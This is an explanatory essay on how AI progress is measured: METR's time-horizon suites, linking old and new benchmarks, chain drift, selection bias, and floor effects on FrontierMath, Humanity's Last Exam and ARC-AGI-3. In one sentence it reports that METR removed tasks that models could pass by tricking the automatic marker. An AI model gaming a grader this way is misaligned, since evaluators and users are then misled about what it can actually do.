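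Kwa estimates that a proper benchmark for 99% reliability would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, more than METR has in its whole suite. This is consistent with the standard rule of thumb that if a model passes 300 out of 300 tasks, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time.

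Faulty tasks are a worse obstacle, because a larger suite doesn't remove them. If 2% of the tasks at every length have a broken marking program, even a perfect model passes only 98%, so every model's 99% horizon is zero and the measure would show no progress however much the models improved. The same faults shift the 50% horizon only slightly, as long as it is far below the length of the suite's longest tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons follow much the same trend, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do so too.

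### What critics object to

The usual complaint is about the error bars. One commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, pointed to the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and concluded that there was too little data for anything reliable. Kwa agrees about single models, saying that the "true" figure for Opus 4.5 could be 3.5 hours or 6.5 and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

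In a comment at Transformer, a publication about AI, Nathan Witkin, who wrote the essay *Against the METR Graph*, argues that other benchmarks share the faults of METR's chart. Defenders of the chart often cite these benchmarks because they show the same trend, measured in other ways. Witkin says that annotators guessed many of their task lengths, the tasks are equally unrealistic, and developers train hard on all of them. If the benchmarks share the chart's bias, their agreement with it is weak evidence that the bias doesn't matter.

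Kwa's main defence is that the suite's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two, it would have counted 13 doublings where there were only 12, and the long-run doubling time would be off by less than a tenth. This argument works well for the trend since 2019 but is much weaker for a single recent year, in which the horizon doubles perhaps three times and the same error would be a third of the total. Kwa passes on a warning from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human completion times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

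The objection about training still stands, despite the range of task lengths. Kwa accepts that any task a computer can mark can also be used for training, so scores on such tasks will tend to overstate how well models do real work. The effect on the measured pace of progress depends on whether the overstatement is growing, which can't be determined from METR's suite.

The data also don't determine the shape of the trend. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's results and found that they matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives the example of the timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Changing the model's assumption about how quickly doublings speed up can move its forecast for the first automated programmer anywhere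 from 2028 to 2050.

### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can rise at varying rates but never falls. A more elaborate version of their model also gives each task its own difficulty, because one of two tasks that both take a person an hour can be much harder for an AI model than the other.

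They found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks in that band are all about equally hard for the models, although some take people 15 times as long as others. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. To check that the flexible curve wasn't fitting noise, they trained it on four-fifths of the task families and scored its predictions for the rest, repeating this for each fifth. It predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The gains came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

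A false slowdown can appear even when the suite has enough long tasks, if each doubling of task length starts to add more difficulty. The horizon's doubling time equals the difficulty added by each doubling of task length, measured in human time, divided by the capability gained per month. Suppose models steadily gain a quarter of a unit of capability a month. The horizon doubles every four months where each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, every month where it adds a quarter of a unit, and every eight months where it adds two units.

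METR's published trend seems unaffected by this distortion. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to hours, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² of 0.996). Because METR assumed a straight line, its chart is in effect a chart of ability labelled in hours. The slope is therefore sound, but a figure of, say, four or ten minutes doesn't mean quite what it seems to. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks are representative and that its human times are meaningful, so their results don't answer Witkin's objections.

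Their analysis gives another reason to worry about the small amount of data. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Later attempts mostly repeat the result of the first, so running a model more often adds little, and narrowing the error bars requires more tasks.

Adding longer tasks could also change the measured trend. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why f, which relates task length to difficulty, should stay linear beyond 30 hours. If difficulty rises steeply there, horizons will grow more slowly even if models keep improving at the same rate, and if it levels off, horizons will jump. METR can't check this with its old tasks or with a fit that assumes f is linear.

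### Levels and trends

Human times are also uncertain because a task's length may rest on two or three people's times or on a guess. METR's intervals leave this uncertainty out, since METR treats each length as an exact number. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carries it through to the horizons and doubling times.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is at most 12 days for a doubling time of four months. The horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which suggest that a task takes longer than the successful people needed, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

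An error that shifts every time horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length does. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of the second kind that METR's public data can't rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easier ones. The longest horizons would then be too low, and the chart would understate the models' progress.

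## How adding new tasks changes the measured rate

METR enlarged its task suite twice in 2026, in January and in November. Longer tasks raise the suite's ceiling, but they can also change the measured pace of progress. In January, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although it was testing mostly the same models. Anyone who uses a rate from an enlarged suite has to work out how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

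### Linking an old test to a new one

Linking puts results from an old and a new test on one scale. It requires either models that were run on both tests or items that appear in both. Epoch AI's index relies on shared models. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours on an old suite and 5 hours on a new one. The analyst then multiplies every new result by 0.8 to put it on the old suite's scale.

That correction is enough only if the two suites differ by the same factor at every level of ability. A more general link works on the logarithms of the horizons:

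log2(h_new) = A × log2(h_old) + B

B raises or lowers every horizon by the same factor. A stretches or squeezes the scale, so that each doubling on the old suite counts as A doublings on the new one. The usual method sets A to the standard deviation of the shared models' results on the new suite divided by their standard deviation on the old one, then chooses B so that the averages match. Estimating A takes at least two shared models, preferably far apart in ability. With only one, an analyst can estimate B but has to assume that A is 1.

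Educational testers have linked exams in this way for decades, and they require both tests to measure the same ability. If the new test contains more mathematics, a model that is unusually good at mathematics will gain more from the switch than the others, and no single conversion will be right for every model.

Shared items must also keep their difficulty. In 1986 the average reading scores of American 9- and 17-year-olds on the National Assessment of Educational Progress appeared to fall by an implausible amount in two years. Many of the questions were the same as in 1984, but the testers had changed the order and timing of the booklets. When they gave the old and new versions to comparable groups of pupils, they found that those changes had caused much of the fall. Albert Beaton, a statistician on the assessment, concluded that a test used to measure change should itself stay the same.

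With AI models, the more common danger is that shared items leak into training data. Suppose a new model would score 73% on the shared items but has seen some of them and scores 88%, so it looks one logit more capable than it is. If it then scores 50% on the new items, the analyst will conclude that those items are one logit harder than they are, and will overestimate the ability of every later model scored on them by one logit.

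Even a sound link does not make the tests interchangeable. Testing specialists use the word "equating" only for linking versions of an exam built to the same plan, such as the spring and autumn papers of one year. Linking an easy test to a much harder one is more like building a single scale for a child's whole schooling, where the choice of method matters a good deal. In the 1980s, American researchers found that an older scaling method showed pupils' abilities spreading out as they grew up, while item response theory could show them bunching together. Extending an AI suite from eight-hour tasks to tasks of several weeks poses the same kind of problem.

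### A small linking error and a false slowdown

Suppose the best time horizon doubles exactly every four months. An evaluator uses an old suite for the first year and a new one afterwards, and tests the model from month 12 on both. The new suite makes every horizon 20% too low, so this model, whose true horizon is 8 hours, should score 6.4 hours on it. By luck it scores 8 hours, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the two suites agree and need no correction.

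| Month | True horizon (hours) | Suite | Horizon on the chart (hours) | Doubling time since the previous point (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Old | 1 | |
| 4 | 2 | Old | 2 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 4 | Old | 4 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 8 | Both | 8 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 16 | New | 12.8 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 32 | New | 25.6 | 4.0 |

Someone who compares the latest eight months with the year before will see the doubling time lengthen from 4 months to 4.8. If D is the true doubling time, e is the factor by which the link is wrong (here 0.8) and T is the length of the period after the splice, then

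measured doublings per month = 1/D + log2(e)/T

The error shrinks as more time passes after the splice. After two years, the same mistake gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, an error that hardly matters. The error matters most in the first months after a change of suite, when readers most want to know whether the trend has held. To keep the false change below a tenth of the true pace over one year, the evaluator would need to get the link right to within about 20%. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 after the January update ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so a link through one model cannot be nearly that precise.

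Using more shared models helps if their errors are independent, but often they aren't. If the new suite happens to contain an easy batch of long tasks, the scores of all the strong models rise together, and averaging over the models doesn't remove that error.

An error in the scale factor A does not shrink with time. If the new suite stretches the scale by a quarter, the evaluator will measure a true doubling time of four months as 3.2 months for as long as they use that suite.

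### Chain drift

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem. People stop buying the goods in an old basket, so the statistical office updates the basket, often every year, and multiplies the yearly price changes together to get a chain-linked index. Even when each yearly change is reasonable, the index as a whole can be wrong, an error that economists call chain drift.

Suppose a shop sells soap and rice at $1 each, and households buy 10 of each. In the second month soap is on sale at 50 cents, and they buy 30 soaps and 5 bags of rice. In the third month the old prices and purchases return, so the index should return to its starting level. The cost of the first month's basket falls from $20 to $15 in the second month, a link of 0.75. The cost of the second month's basket rises from $20 to $35 in the third month, a link of 1.75. Multiplying the links gives 1.31, so the index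 ends 31% above where it started.

Benchmarks have the same weakness when each version is linked only to the one before. If each yearly update overstates models' horizons by 15%, the measured horizon will be twice as long as it should be after five updates, and the measured rate of progress will be too high by 0.2 doublings per year. Random errors of the same size do much less harm because they partly cancel, and five of them would typically leave the horizon about a third too high or too low.

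An evaluator can check for drift by running an old model on the newest suite and comparing the direct result with the chained one. This gets harder as old models become unavailable. When METR updated its suite in January, it re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR also skipped models that had been far from the frontier when they came out.

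### What METR's January update changed

METR calls its original suite Time Horizon 1 (TH1) and the January version TH1.1. The total rose from 170 tasks to 228, and the number estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR says it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 by changing the description, the estimated human time or both. The 102 tasks it left unchanged make up less than half of the new suite.

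All the added tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that METR had already drawn on for the first suite. They were not ready for the original paper but later passed METR's quality checks. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, faulty marking programs or tasks that models could pass by tricking the marker.

The larger suite made the estimates more precise, as METR intended. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. The doubling time also fell, from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth per year from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. METR puts the difference at 20%, which is the fall in the doubling time. Measured in doublings per year, progress looked 26% faster.

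The change came from both ends of the scale. These are the models that METR lists with a horizon on both suites:

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | -35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | -57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
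| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The linking formula gives an A of 1.27 for these seven models and a B close to -1.6. The two suites give the same result at a horizon of about one hour. Below that, models' measured horizons tend to fall on the new suite, and above it they tend to rise. This stretches the scale by about a quarter, which is enough to explain the whole change in the doubling time. The stretch depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. For the five 2025 models alone, A is only 1.06, because their horizons mostly rose together, by 23% on average.

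METR had also switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. The horizon for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 when only the software changed, then rose to about 120 on the new tasks, so the new tasks raised it by more than the net change. METR also tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, and its horizon still fell by 35%. METR concludes that the software accounts for a small share of the changes, and that the tasks and chance variation between runs account for most of them.

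METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it doesn't identify which tasks widened the gap between weak and strong models' horizons. Short tasks that are hard for their length would lower weak models' horizons, and long tasks that are easy for their length would raise strong models' horizons. Overestimated human times could also make long tasks look easy for their length. METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 long tasks in the old suite and only 5 of the 31 in the new one, so it relied on estimates for the added long tasks. Repairs to tasks may have contributed too, since a broken marking program that rejects correct work lowers strong models' scores most.

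The new doubling time falls barely inside the old one's interval of 129 to 211 days. METR notes that this interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 kept most of the old tasks, so the two estimates should be closer than if they came from independent sets, and falling inside the interval gives little reassurance that they agree.

The trend from 2019 stayed at 196 days under both versions, but this is limited evidence that the suites agree. METR did not re-test the three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and used their TH1 values in both trends, so the new tasks could not change the earliest points. The new line also fits slightly worse, because the GPT-4 results now fall below it and the latest results are above it.

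METR's main lesson was that it had no fixed rule for which tasks belong in the suite. A statistical office can choose the basket for a price index from surveys of what households buy. METR says its tasks draw on the skills that research and software engineering require, but nobody has surveyed the tasks that software engineers do and sampled from the results. Without a defined population of tasks, a new version has no correct mix to match, and METR can only judge the new suite to be better overall.

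Some readers took the new rate to reflect a change in the models. The post *METR Time Horizons* treats the update as evidence of roughly tenfold growth a year and contrasts the recent pace with METR's original figure of one doubling every seven months. It raises the possibility of an artefact and checks the result against Epoch AI's index, whose growth also sped up in 2024. METR's own comparison shows that about two-thirds of the apparent acceleration was there before the tasks changed, so the task change could explain the remaining third. For models since 2024, the doubling time on the old suite was already 109 days, or 3.4 doublings a year, against 1.9 on the long-run trend. The new suite raised the rate to 4.1.

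### The November suite

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that the January suite soon ran short of hard tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced a suite called TH2, whose longest tasks take a person about 200 hours, or five working weeks, compared with 30 hours before. TH2 also contains more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Faisal adds that most of the human completion times are estimates.

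Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, with a range from about 5-fold to about 50-fold. The earlier TH1.1 estimates of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024 both fall inside the interval. The result is good evidence that rapid growth continued while METR's chart did not change. It can't establish whether the pace rose or fell, because both the tasks and the leading models changed between the two estimates.

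Errors in the estimated times could also change the slope of the new trend. Suppose the experts judged eight-hour tasks correctly but overestimated the longest ones by half, so that a task listed at 200 hours really takes 133. The listed times span 4.6 doublings, from 8 to 200 hours, but the true times span only 4.1. If the measured doubling time over that range were 3.6 months, the true one would be about 4.1 months. Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis found that human time converts unevenly into difficulty for AI models. They recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks.

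The new suite may not last long either. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the trend holds, its successors will reach 200 hours in about eight months, or between five and eleven months at the ends of the interval. The estimates would become unreliable before then. On the January suite, METR set the limit for reliable estimates at 16 hours, about half the length of the longest task. The same proportion would put the new limit near 100 hours, which the successors would reach in under five months.

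Models did much worse on the tasks METR added that have no automatic check. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff judged useful. They also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

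Two grades a year apart are not enough to estimate a growth rate. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. An evaluator could add such tasks to the main suite, but that would break the condition that both tests measure the same ability. The combined trend would slow as soon as they were added, only because they are harder for models, and readers might mistake this for slower progress in programming. A separate series avoids that problem but needs years to collect enough points to show a trend.

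### Why long tasks are hard to add

The obvious remedy for a shortage of long tasks is to write more of them, but the first obstacle is timing people on them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost easily more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of the tasks themselves. At the same hourly cost, doing this for 50 tasks of 200 hours would take 20,000 hours and cost over six million dollars. The actual cost would be higher, because METR averages only successful attempts and would still have to pay the people who fail.

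Collecting human completion times is difficult as well as expensive. METR's staff spent several researcher-years collecting them for HCAST and for RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research problems, and the data still has gaps. Fewer people can complete longer, more specialised tasks. Each attempt also takes weeks of calendar time, and better models may have been released by the time the results arrive.

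METR's researchers are looking for cheaper ways to set difficulty. They could train AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a person, checking the estimates against tasks with known times, or use data on work that people are doing anyway. Some of these measures would not be in human hours, so the new results could not directly continue the old chart. To link the two systems, evaluators would need to test a good set of models under both.

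Models partly saturated MirrorCode, a benchmark in which they rebuild existing programs, while METR and Epoch AI were still building it, even though existing software supplied large projects for it. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI thought would take a human engineer weeks. METR's time-horizon estimate for the same model was about 12 hours.

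The two results are compatible because the tasks are different. A model working on MirrorCode can compare its output with the original program's, so it gets immediate feedback on almost every step. Most long projects lack such feedback, and METR found the MirrorCode tasks less representative of its existing suite than it had hoped.

Putting such tasks into the suite could have changed the trend substantially. Suppose an AI model finds a 40-hour rebuilding task about as hard as an ordinary five-hour task. If all the long tasks in a new suite were of this kind, a model with a true horizon of five hours would have a measured horizon of 40 hours. The choice of tasks alone would add three doublings, equal to a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Leaving all such tasks out is also a choice, because some real long projects come with a working example to copy.

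A related bias arises because evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can mark. Naam points out that this selects clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work. The bias may grow with task length, since a two-hour programming problem often has a clean test and a project of several weeks seldom does. If so, the long tasks in a suite will be more artificial than the short ones, and models will seem to improve faster on the suite than they would on ordinary work.

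Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than one would expect from converting Epoch AI's index into hours. That conversion is uncertain, but the point about selection does not depend on it. The open-ended tasks in METR's November suite partly address that point.

### Tasks that current models fail

Discarding the candidate tasks that the best current model can do lets in faulty items, and it also puts that model at a disadvantage on the finished test.

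Suppose there are 200 candidate tasks, and two equally capable models from different developers each pass 100 of them. The designer keeps the 100 that the first model failed. If results repeat from one attempt to the next, as they mostly do on METR's tasks, the first model scores close to zero on the benchmark. The second has somewhat different strengths and passes perhaps 30. If the second model comes out three months after the first, the chart will show a gain of about 30 points, even though the models are equally capable.

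On a time-horizon chart, the same selection can produce either a false slowdown or a false acceleration, depending on how the evaluator joins the suites. Suppose a model has a 10-hour horizon on the old suite, and a successor released four months later would have a 20-hour horizon on it. The new suite contains tasks that are hard for AI models given their length, which lowers every model's horizon by 20%. The evaluator also used the older model to filter the tasks, so its horizon falls by a further 30%, to 5.6 hours, while the successor's is 16 hours. The horizon therefore appears to grow 1.6-fold if the evaluator keeps the older model's score from the old suite, and about 2.9-fold if both models are scored on the new suite, compared with a doubling on the old suite.

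| How the evaluator joins the suites | Older model (hours) | Successor (hours) | Apparent doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values on the old scale | 10 | 20 | 4.0 |
| No link: old suite, then new suite | 10 | 16 | 5.9 |
| Link through the model that did the filtering | 10 | 28.6 | 2.6 |
| Link through models that played no part in the filtering | 10 | 20 | 4.0 |

Without a link between the old and new suites, the harder tasks make progress appear to slow. If the evaluator links the suites through the model used to filter the tasks, the correction is too large, because it applies that model's disadvantage to every model. The successor's measured horizon is then 43% too high, and progress appears to have sped up by half.

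This kind of error can also accumulate into chain drift. Designers would naturally link two suites using the best model available when the new suite appears, which is often the model they used to choose the tasks. If they do this at every update, each link errs in the same direction. With one update a year and the numbers in this example, a true pace of three doublings a year would appear as 3.5 indefinitely.

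Selecting tasks by how long they take humans is safer, because human times don't depend on which model is leading. METR organises its suite by length, and the January additions entered after quality checks on the tasks themselves. But when METR announced that update, it described its shortage as one of tasks that the latest models cannot perform, and a designer looking for long tasks can easily start looking for tasks that models fail. If a designer drafts ten 100-hour projects and drops the four that a model finishes overnight, the remaining six have been selected by model performance, even if they are labelled only by length. They will be harder for models than typical 100-hour work, and the suite will lack four tasks that showed how capable the model already was.

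Evaluators can guard against selection bias by fixing the rules for including a task before running any model on it, and by keeping the tasks that turn out to be easy. If they need to filter tasks, they can use one group of models to filter and another to link the new tasks to the old ones. Publishing the rejected tasks, with the models' results on them, would let others estimate how much the selection changed the measured rate.

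## Floor effects on new hard benchmarks and apparent sudden jumps

When a benchmark runs out of useful items, designers usually replace it with one that current models mostly fail. Scores on the new test often stay near zero for months and then climb past 50% within a year. The climb sometimes reflects a leap in AI ability, as commentators say, but steady progress can produce the same chart because the logistic curve relating ability to score is as flat at the bottom as at the top.

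### The lower half of the curve

Far below a test's difficulty, e^(c-d) is a small number, and the formula for the expected score simplifies to

p ≈ e^(c - d)

When a score is near zero, each one-logit gain in capability multiplies it by about 2.7, which still leaves it very low. The table follows a series of models that gain one logit a year on a test of 50 equally difficult items, with no credit for guessing.

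| Year | Capability minus difficulty (logits) | Expected score | Gain (points) | Odds of success | Chance of solving none of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -5 | 0.7% | | 1 to 148 | 71% |
| 2 | -4 | 1.8% | 1 | 1 to 55 | 40% |
| 3 | -3 | 5% | 3 | 1 to 20 | 9% |
| 4 | -2 | 12% | 7 | 1 to 7.4 | 0.2% |
| 5 | -1 | 27% | 15 | 1 to 2.7 | 0% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 1 to 1 | 0% |

The score rises four percentage points in the first two years and 45 in the next three, but the odds improve 2.7-fold every year, because the odds p/(1-p) equal e^(c-d). Near the floor, the odds and the score are almost the same number, so a rise from 0.5% to 1% is about as much progress as a rise from 1% to 2%.

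The odds are hard to measure near the floor, though. In year 2, the model has a 40% chance of solving nothing, and the logit of a zero score is undefined. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the second version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, treats scores below 5% as noise. An analyst can therefore often establish that progress was steady only after scores have started to rise.

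### Scoring that gives nothing for partial success

FrontierMath awards one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, as Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) explains. If a problem takes ten steps and each must be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems (0.8 to the tenth power). At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Between 80% and 95% per step, a score that gave credit for each step would rise by 15 points, while the all-or-nothing score rises by 49.

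Converting the scores to logits doesn't repair this. Suppose the model gains one logit a year on each step:

| Year | Reliability per step | Ten-step problems solved | Gain after converting that score to logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | |
| 2 | 73% | 4% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 88% | 28% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 95% | 62% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 1.1 |

The converted gains start far too large and shrink towards the true value of one, so the analyst sees a burst of progress and then a slowdown, neither of which happened. The calculation assumes that errors on different steps are independent and never corrected. Models that can check their work with code, as they can on FrontierMath, recover from some errors, so the real effect is smaller.

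A pass mark has a similar effect. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax advisers' work, counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets 95% of a marking scheme, and the best model in late 2026 passes 10.8% of the time. If the scheme had 20 equally weighted points, a model that met each one 82% of the time would pass about 10% of attempts, and one that met each 92% of the time would pass about 52%. A model can therefore have a low pass rate on such a test even when its work is mostly right.

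ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions whose rules and goal the player has to discover, has the steepest rule of this kind. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a level's score is the square of the ratio of human moves to model moves. A model that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first two, with twice the human number of moves, scores 5%, while a model that finishes all five in the human number of moves scores 100%.

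### Questions chosen because models failed them

Early scores on Humanity's Last Exam were near zero partly by design. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would get wrong. About 13,000 attempts succeeded, and human reviewers reduced those questions to 2,500.

A filter that keeps only the questions a model gets wrong will drop some it got right by luck and keep some it got wrong by bad luck. Suppose a model reliably answers 1,000 of 10,000 candidate questions, never answers 8,000 of them, and gets the other 1,000 right half the time. On one attempt it fails about 8,500, and the designers keep those. If the same model then takes the finished exam without having improved, it will get about 250 of the 500 remaining borderline questions right and score about 2.9%.

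Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress. The distortion is worst in the log-odds, which are otherwise the fairest measure of progress near the floor. A rise from 0.5% to 2.9% is 1.8 logits, nearly two years of progress at the pace in the first table. A trend line should therefore leave out the models used for the filtering.

The filter also lets in questions with wrong answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Such questions distort the measured pace of progress mainly at higher scores. Near the floor they have little effect, because they lower every score by about the same proportion and so barely change the ratio between two scores.

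### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

At the exam's launch in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, o1 scored 8.0% and o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of the year. *ReThinker* (2026) puts Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 25%, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports a record of 48.4% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. By the summer, a few months after the date Phan and colleagues had suggested, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 55.5%.

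On Epoch AI's index, this looks like ordinary progress. The index rose from 142.7 for o1 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, while the exam score rose by 2.7 logits. That is 0.13 logits per index point, between the slopes of WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21). The comparison is rough, since the exam scores come from different testers and settings.

The rise in FrontierMath scores looks more like a sudden jump. The best score at launch in late 2024 was about 2%. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author later wrote problems for the benchmark, recalls the belief that models would not exceed 5% for years, but they reached 10% to 25% within months. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives 24.8% for GPT-5 in September 2025, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives 87% for Claude Fable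 5. These scores are for Tiers 1 to 3, the easier part of the benchmark, and the dates are the models' release dates.

| Period | Best score | Gain (points) | Gain (logits) | Logits per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to August 2025 | 2% to 24.8% | 23 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | 24.8% to 87% | 62 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

The pace of progress more than doubled in points but was about steady in logits. However, Epoch AI repaired the benchmark in June, just before the last score. If no model could solve the one-third of problems that its review had flagged, GPT-5, which scored 24.8%, solved 37% of the sound problems, and the pace in the second period falls to 0.24 logits a month, a third below the pace in the first. The launch score rests on a handful of solved problems, so none of these rates is precise, but there is no sign in logits of the acceleration seen in points.

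There was also an early sign that scores would soon rise steeply. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in at least one run, about twice the best score in a single run. Many unsolved problems must therefore have been only slightly out of reach. Epoch AI estimated that less than 70% of the benchmark was within reach of the models of the day, and newer models passed 70% within months.

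Scores on Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, have risen even faster. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38% by March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for that model in September. Part of the rise again came from repairs to the benchmark, in which Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had been unsolvable, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers were 62% of the sound problems, and up to half of the rise from 38% to 88% could have come from the repairs.

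Leaked problems are a less likely cause. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. With so few problems the gap could be chance, but a leak would be expected to raise the score on the problems OpenAI has access to.

### ARC-AGI-3: from 0.5% to 100% in under eight months

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, had ten members of the public try each candidate game for ARC-AGI-3 and kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. It also rejected levels that a program pressing buttons at random could win more than once in 10,000 tries. Since people can finish every game, the test has no hidden ceiling of the kind that faulty questions create.

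The best scores come from the paper and from ARC Prize's *Results*. The March figure for ARC-AGI-2 is from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 68.8% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | 92.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 90.4% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | 95.8% |

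In spring, ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* cited GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% as evidence that models were far from human ability. The scoring rule made the gap look very wide, and it also made the gap seem to close abruptly.

The way ARC Prize ran the models mattered as much. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scores 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it writes for itself, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. At the lowest reasoning effort above none, the scores are 17.5% and 98.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in July probably understated that model's ability for a related reason. OpenAI claimed that the model beat Claude Opus 5 when run with OpenAI's newest interface and two extra settings. The Decoder reads a reply by François Chollet, who designed the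 benchmark, as conceding that the original test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

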